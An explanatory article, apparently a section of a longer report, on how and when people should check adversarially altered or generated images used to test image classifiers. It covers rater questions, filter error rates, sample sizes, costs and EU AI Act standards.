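Several newer models agree closely with people when they have something to compare an answer with. In *BabyVision* (2026), Gemini-3-Flash judged whether another model had marked the right solution on a picture, such as the path through a maze. Given a correct solution prepared by a person, it agreed with human judges on 269 of 280 pictures (96.1%). In *VRIQ* (2026), GPT-5.2 judged whether 1,045 written descriptions of visual puzzles were correct, and agreed with people on 92.8% of them, with a kappa of 0.86.

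Those kappas and percentages are far better than anything DAIV or SelfOracle achieved, but the tasks were easier in one important way, because the judge only had to compare an answer with a correct solution. An altered image has no such solution until someone asks people what they see.

*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) comes closer to the problem of strange images, because it tested models on blank or unrelated pictures and checked whether their replies described things that weren't there. A software judge that could see the picture agreed with people's final verdicts with a kappa of 0.63, and one that saw only the text reached 0.47. The better judge's score was close to the 0.67 agreement between two people who labelled the replies separately.

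The software's mistakes were mostly false alarms, though. It caught 96% of the replies that people considered made up, but people accepted about 40% of the replies it flagged. It did well on blank pictures and worse on unrelated ones, where it is harder to decide what counts as a description of the picture.

None of these studies used adversarial images, which may fool the software judge as well as the model under attack. Claude 3.5 described the altered pizza photograph as chickens. A tester who relied on that description would have thrown out an image that might still look like a pizza to people. This error is most likely with images that transfer well between models.

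### What gets through a filter

Suppose an attack produces 10,000 candidate images, of which 3,000 are decipherable, and a researcher wants to keep only the undecipherable ones. A program removes 90% of the decipherable images but also wrongly removes 10% of the undecipherable ones. That leaves 300 decipherable images and 6,300 undecipherable ones, so about 4.5% of the remaining 6,600 are still decipherable.

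A second program with the same error rates would reduce this to 30 out of 5,700, or 0.5%, if its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first. In general, if a share d of the candidates is decipherable and each program catches a share c of those and wrongly drops a share w of the rest, the odds that an image is decipherable after n independent programs are

d / (1 − d) × ((1 − c) / (1 − w))ⁿ

Here (1 − c) / (1 − w) is 0.1 / 0.9, so each program divides the odds by nine. But that only works if the programs make unrelated mistakes. If both find the same images difficult, the second will catch fewer of the images that the first missed:

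| Programs used | Decipherable images left | Undecipherable images left | Share decipherable |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,000 | 7,000 | 30% |
| One | 300 | 6,300 | 4.5% |
| Two, with unrelated mistakes | 30 | 5,670 | 0.5% |
| Two, where the second catches half of what the first missed | 150 | 5,670 | 2.6% |
| Two, where the second catches nothing that the first missed | 300 | 5,670 | 5.0% |

In the last row, adding a program makes the result slightly worse, because it removes only images that the researcher wanted to keep.

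The case in that row does occur in practice. DAIV passed 55 images that people couldn't recognise. SelfOracle rejected 31% of unrecognisable images overall, so if its mistakes were unrelated to DAIV's, it should have caught about 17 of the 55. Judging by Riccio and Tonella's counts, it caught none. The two programs used very similar autoencoders trained on the same pictures, which probably explains why they missed the same images.

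Using models from different companies may help. *VRIQ* used GPT-5.2 both to draft the reference descriptions and as a judge. It added Claude Opus 4.8 as a second judge because a judge from the same family as the drafting model might share the descriptions' biases. But models from different companies can still make the same mistakes, as the altered pizza shows, so a researcher would have to measure how much their errors overlap.

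The result also depends on how many of the candidates are decipherable. If 9,000 of the 10,000 were decipherable, the same program would leave 900 decipherable images and 900 undecipherable ones. Attacks that work on many networks may well produce a mixture like this, because their images more often contain something that people recognise.

A program's error rates can also change from one attack to the next. GPT-4o flagged 95% of NCF's pictures but only 29% of AdvPP's. If the program in the example caught only 29% of the decipherable images, 2,130 of the 8,430 images it kept would be decipherable, or about one in four. The researcher couldn't discover this from the program's output, because it would have flagged neither the images it missed nor the ones it was right to keep. To find the missed images, the researcher would have to show at least some of the kept images to people.

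## Where should people come into the testing of an image model?

A researcher who can't afford to show every image to people has to decide which ones they should look at, and when. Most tests of an image model run in the same order. Someone collects candidate images from an attack or an image generator and settles which answer will count as correct for each. The model then classifies the images, and the researchers turn its answers into a score. People can step in at several points:

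| Human check | When | What it fixes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject candidates | Before the model runs | Removes images that don't clearly show what they should | Loses images that have turned into something else people recognise |
| Relabel | Before scoring | Gives each image the label that people see | Images on which people disagree |
| Review the failures | After the model runs | Removes "errors" that weren't errors | Successes that the model didn't deserve |
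| Audit a random sample | Before reporting the score | Estimates how many images are invalid | Doesn't identify the invalid images outside the sample |

Researchers often combine human checks with software. *Knowing What Not to Answer* (2026), which tests whether vision-language models refuse the right parts of a request, filtered its samples with a program and then had Mechanical Turk workers check every image in the test set. *BLEnD-Vis* (2025), a test of cultural knowledge, had people check only a sample of its main image collection.

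One round of checking is enough for a fixed set of images, but not for tests like RobustBench that attack each model separately.

Relabelling images can change how classifiers compare even when nobody has attacked the images. Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020), in *Are we done with ImageNet?*, collected new human labels for the photographs that researchers use to score ImageNet classifiers. The gains of recent classifiers were substantially smaller on these labels than on the original ones. Some of the apparent progress had probably come from learning the quirks of the original labels.

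### What happens when people review only the failures

Reviewing only the failures, as Bartoldson and colleagues did, can never lower a score. If a model gets S images right and F wrong, and raters find that a share v of the failures is invalid, the corrected score is

S / (S + (1 − v) × F)

This can't be lower than the unchecked score, S / (S + F), because raters can remove failures but never successes.

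Reviewing only failures can also favour the wrong model. Suppose an attack alters 1,000 pictures, and 100 of them now clearly show something else. Two models each get 720 of the other 900 right. On the 100 pictures that now show something else, model A always gives the source label, while model B always gives the label that matches what people now see.

| Human check | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
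| None | 820 of 1,000, or 82% | 720 of 1,000, or 72% |
| Review failures and drop the invalid ones | 820 of 1,000, or 82% | 720 of 900, or 80% |
| Review everything and drop the invalid images | 720 of 900, or 80% | 720 of 900, or 80% |
| Review everything and relabel | 720 of 1,000, or 72% | 820 of 1,000, or 82% |

Model B's answers match people's more often than Model A's do, but Model B scores higher only if raters look at and relabel every image. Raters who see only failures miss Model A's 100 undeserved successes.

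Reviewing only the failures is enough to support the narrower claim that an attack works. In this example, raters would confirm that each model failed on 180 pictures that still showed the original object, and the researcher could report that number. To report a model's accuracy, the researcher also needs raters to review the pictures the model got right, preferably mixed with the failures so that raters can't tell which are which.

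### A contest that depended on human judges

*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed a contest in which people would decide which attacks counted. Defenders would submit a model that answered "bird" or "bicycle", or declined to answer. Attackers could send it any picture. To break the model, they needed one unmistakable picture of a bird or a bicycle that the model confidently labelled as the other. Attackers didn't have to start from a labelled photograph, so there might be no original label to score the model's answer against.

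At least three raters would look at each picture. They said separately whether it contained a bird and whether it contained a bicycle, including toys and drawings of either. A rater could say "definitely" only if confident that no other rater would say the opposite. A picture counted only if every rater answered "definitely yes" for one and "definitely no" for the other. The bird or bicycle also had to be real, complete and unobstructed, and fill at least half of the picture.

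A model could decline to label any picture an attacker sent, but on a private set of ordinary pictures it could decline no more than 20% and had to label the rest correctly. The first model to remain unbroken for 90 days would win half the prize money.

Requiring all the raters to agree makes it unlikely that an unclear picture will count. If three raters are each right 85% of the time and make independent mistakes, they will all accept an unclear picture about 1 time in 300 (0.15³) and a good picture 61% of the time (0.85³). Brown and colleagues expected attackers whose pictures were rejected to send similar ones, so losing good pictures wouldn't matter much.

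But each team could send ten pictures a day, or 900 in 90 days. Suppose all 900 were unclear and the model confidently gave each one an answer that the raters could mistakenly count as wrong. The chance that the raters would make this mistake at least once is about 95%. The contest therefore needed its appeals process, which let defenders ask a review board to look at a disputed picture again.

The organisers began with a warm-up against three fixed attacks. The project's page, *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge*, lists a December 2019 entry by Chongli Qin and Jonathan Uesato that scored 100% against all three. The entry was allowed to ignore the fifth of the images on which its confidence was lowest. In April 2020, the organisers wrote that they were verifying the entry and preparing to launch the full contest. A 2024 record in Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, shows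 no changes to the project's code since September 2020. The full contest apparently never began, so attackers never tested its rules for raters.

A later contest did use human judges. In *Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition*, Chen, Mao and colleagues (2021) report that about 100 teams altered ImageNet photographs to fool classifiers, with no limit on the changes. Software scored the first two stages. In the final stage, five people compared each altered photograph with its original and voted on whether its meaning had changed. If most thought it had, the photograph scored nothing. Otherwise, its score depended on how good it looked.

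Among the top five teams, GoodAdv had the fourth-best software score in the second stage but came second in the final. The final used different photographs, so the human judges may not be the only reason it placed higher. The judges looked only at photographs that had fooled the classifier, which was fair here because the others scored zero.

### How people filtered ImageNet-D

*ImageNet-D* (Zhang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) used people to filter a fixed set of difficult images. The researchers used the image generator Stable Diffusion to create pictures of 113 kinds of object with unusual backgrounds, textures or materials, such as a backpack in a wheat field. CLIP classified about 95% of these images correctly, which made them too easy for a useful test, so the researchers kept only images that four models all got wrong.

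Selecting images like this makes human checks much more important. Suppose that 200 of 10,000 generated images don't show the requested object. If all four models "fail" on 90% of those and on 2% of the good images, the researchers will keep 180 bad images and 196 good ones. The share of bad images will have risen from 2% to almost half.

Graduate students checked the selected images first, and then workers on Mechanical Turk checked the students' judgements:

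1. The workers practised on two images and saw the correct answers.
2. They judged up to 20 images at a time, answering two yes-or-no questions about each. One was whether they could recognise the desired object, such as a chair, and the other was whether the object shown could be used as one.
3. The images included an obvious example of the object, an image of something else and repeated images. Zhang and colleagues discarded the answers of anyone who got these wrong or contradicted themselves.

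Ten workers judged each image. Zhang and colleagues report 91.09% agreement on a sample of the final collection, which contains 4,835 images.

The scores on ImageNet-D don't show how often models fail on generated images in general, because the dataset excludes the easy ones. The scores are also hard to compare. A version of CLIP that wasn't used to select the images got 21.9% right when it chose among many labels. The vision-language model LLaVa got 49.65%, but it chose between only the correct label and one plausible wrong label, so guessing would have scored about 50%.

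### What to ask the raters

The workers who checked ImageNet-D saw a label and decided whether it fitted the image. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2020) found in *From ImageNet to Image Classification* that people readily say yes to such questions. The researchers collected about 14 possible labels for each of 10,000 ImageNet photographs, using ten models and ImageNet itself, and had people judge each label on its own. For nearly 40% of the photographs, people accepted another label at least as often as the official one.

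The researchers then showed new raters the most plausible labels together and asked them to choose one for each object. These raters selected far fewer labels, but their label for the main object matched the official one in only about 80% of the photographs.

The way the question is asked matters when a test depends on whether an image keeps its original label after an attack. A person asked only whether a distorted picture shows a cat might say yes, even if they would choose "fox" when offered both labels. The picture would then stay in the test as a cat. Brown and colleagues reduced this risk by asking about birds and bicycles separately and requiring a definite no to one of them.

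The best question depends on what the researcher wants to know:

| Question | Has the source label survived? | Can people decipher the image? |
|---|---|---|
| "What is this?", with no options | Good, because nothing suggests an answer | Too hard, because few people would say "bagel" unprompted |
| "Is this a cat?" | Too easy, because people accept several labels | Too easy, for the same reason |
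| A short list with the source label, its rivals and "nothing clear" | Good, especially when there are many possible labels | Unsuitable, because people may simply pick the source label |
| The machine's label and random foils | Unsuitable, because the source label is missing | Shows whether people get any hint of the machine's label |
| The machine's label and closely matched foils | Unsuitable, because the source label is missing | Shows whether people can tell the label from its closest rivals |

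Letting raters name the image freely works well for digits, because there are only ten possible answers. With ImageNet, someone has to decide which of its many dog breeds a rater meant by "dog", so a short list of labels is more practical. Researchers can build the list as Tsipras and colleagues did, by collecting several models' answers and asking people to narrow them down. It should include the label that the attacked model gave, or raters can't report that the model was right.

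To test whether people can decipher a perturbed image, researchers should leave the source label out of the answer choices, as Zhou and Firestone did with the digits. They also have to choose the foils carefully, because that choice largely determined the results when Dujmović and colleagues tested the same ten patterns with two sets of foils.

Which foils are fair depends on the claim. Researchers should use random foils to support a claim that an attack produces undecipherable images, because people's failure at an easy task is stronger evidence. If the claim is that people see what the machine sees, the foils should be closely matched, since random ones are often too easy to rule out.

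Limiting the viewing time changes the results too. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues found that an attack can sway people who answer quickly after a glimpse. But people can also miss a detail in a glimpse that they would find if they kept looking. Anyone who claims that people can't decipher an image should therefore test it with and without a time limit.

Raters checking whether an image still matches its source label should normally have as long as they want. A time limit causes mistakes even on ordinary pictures, so raters would reject some valid images because they hadn't seen them properly. A limit makes sense if the test is about people who have only a moment to look, such as drivers passing a sign. Raters should then also see unaltered pictures for the same length of time, so that researchers can separate the effects of the attack and the time limit.

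### How many images people need to check

A random sample is often enough to show whether invalid images are a serious problem. To estimate a share p to within a margin d, with 95% confidence, researchers need about

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / d²

images. If they expect 10% of the images to be invalid and want to be within three percentage points, this gives 3.84 × 0.09 / 0.0009, or 385 images. With five raters each, that is 1,925 judgements. Getting within one point would take 3,458 images.

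Bartoldson and colleagues could have used a sample like this to check their corrected score of 79.49%. Suppose they had rated 385 of the 7,371 photographs that their network got right and found 5% invalid. The true share of invalid photographs among the 7,371 would probably be between 2.8% and 7.2%, which would put the corrected score between 78.2% and 79.0%. Rating a few hundred more photographs would have removed most of the doubt about the ones the network got right.

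The judgements needn't cost much. In the SCOOTER procedure, Fazlija and colleagues recommend paying raters about £9 an hour for a session of about 18 minutes. With 100 test images per person, the £215 cost of a 50-person study comes to 4.3 pence per rating. At that price, the total costs would be:

| What people check, with five raters per image | Judgements | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| 385 images for one model | 1,925 | £83 |
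| 10,000 images for one model | 50,000 | £2,150 |
| 385 images for each of 98 models | 188,650 | £8,100 |
| 10,000 images for each of 98 models | 4,900,000 | £211,000 |

The last two rows use the number of models in RobustBench's main CIFAR-10 ranking. Choosing from a list of labels may take longer than judging whether a picture looks altered, so the real costs could be higher. But most laboratories could afford a sample even at twice the price.

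### Why more raters don't always help

Using five raters per image makes individual mistakes less important. If each is right 85% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the probability that at least three of the five are right is

0.85⁵ + 5 × 0.85⁴ × 0.15 + 10 × 0.85³ × 0.15² ≈ 0.973

The remaining mistakes still distort the result. Suppose that 10% of the images are invalid and that raters are equally likely to misjudge valid and invalid ones. On average, a majority of five would call about 12% of the images invalid, and a single rater per image would call 22% invalid, because there are more valid images to misjudge. Checking more images makes these estimates more precise but doesn't bring them closer to 10%.

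Researchers can correct for this if they know how often raters are wrong. If a majority is wrong with probability e, then

true share = (measured share − e) / (1 − 2e)

With a measured share of 12.1% and e = 2.7%, this gives back about 10%. To estimate e, they can mix in images whose correct answers they know. These images have to be about as difficult as the others, because someone who can tell an undistorted chair from a ladle may still struggle with a distorted one.

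None of this works if raters share a mistake. Tsipras and colleagues found several pairs of labels, such as "rifle" and "assault rifle", where people often accepted both labels for photographs of either one. People who don't know the difference are all likely to make the same error.

If every rater gets the same 10% of images wrong and is right 94.4% of the time on the rest, each rater's overall accuracy is 85%. A majority of five is then right only about 90% of the time, compared with 97% if their errors were independent, and even 100 raters per image couldn't raise it above 90%.

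Agreement between raters doesn't reveal mistakes they share. The 91% agreement on ImageNet-D shows that the workers were consistent, but they could all have accepted the same wrong label. Showing the competing labels side by side helps when the question caused the mistake. If raters don't know the difference between the labels, researchers need to use experts, explain the difference or merge the labels.

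### What official texts require

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act covers the accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity of high-risk AI systems. Much of the technical detail will come from standards. According to its *General FAQ*, the European Commission has requested standards on all three subjects. It has also requested one on human oversight, but that concerns people supervising an AI system, not checking its test images.

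The standards matter because companies can use them to show that they comply with the law. Under the European Commission's *Draft standardisation request for the AI Act*, a high-risk system that meets the official standards would be presumed to meet the requirements those standards cover.

CEN and CENELEC (2025), the European standards bodies, aimed to have the main standards ready by the end of 2026. DIN, the German standards body, still lists the part on accuracy and robustness as a draft on its *AI trustworthiness framework* page. The cybersecurity standard is also a draft, with publication planned for January 2027 according to iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* page.

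*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) is a taxonomy of attacks and defences written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It gives researchers a common vocabulary but doesn't set a required procedure for testing a model.

As of October 2026, no European robustness standard under the AI Act is finished, so a company testing an image model has to decide for itself whether people should check the images, how many they should check, and what to ask them.
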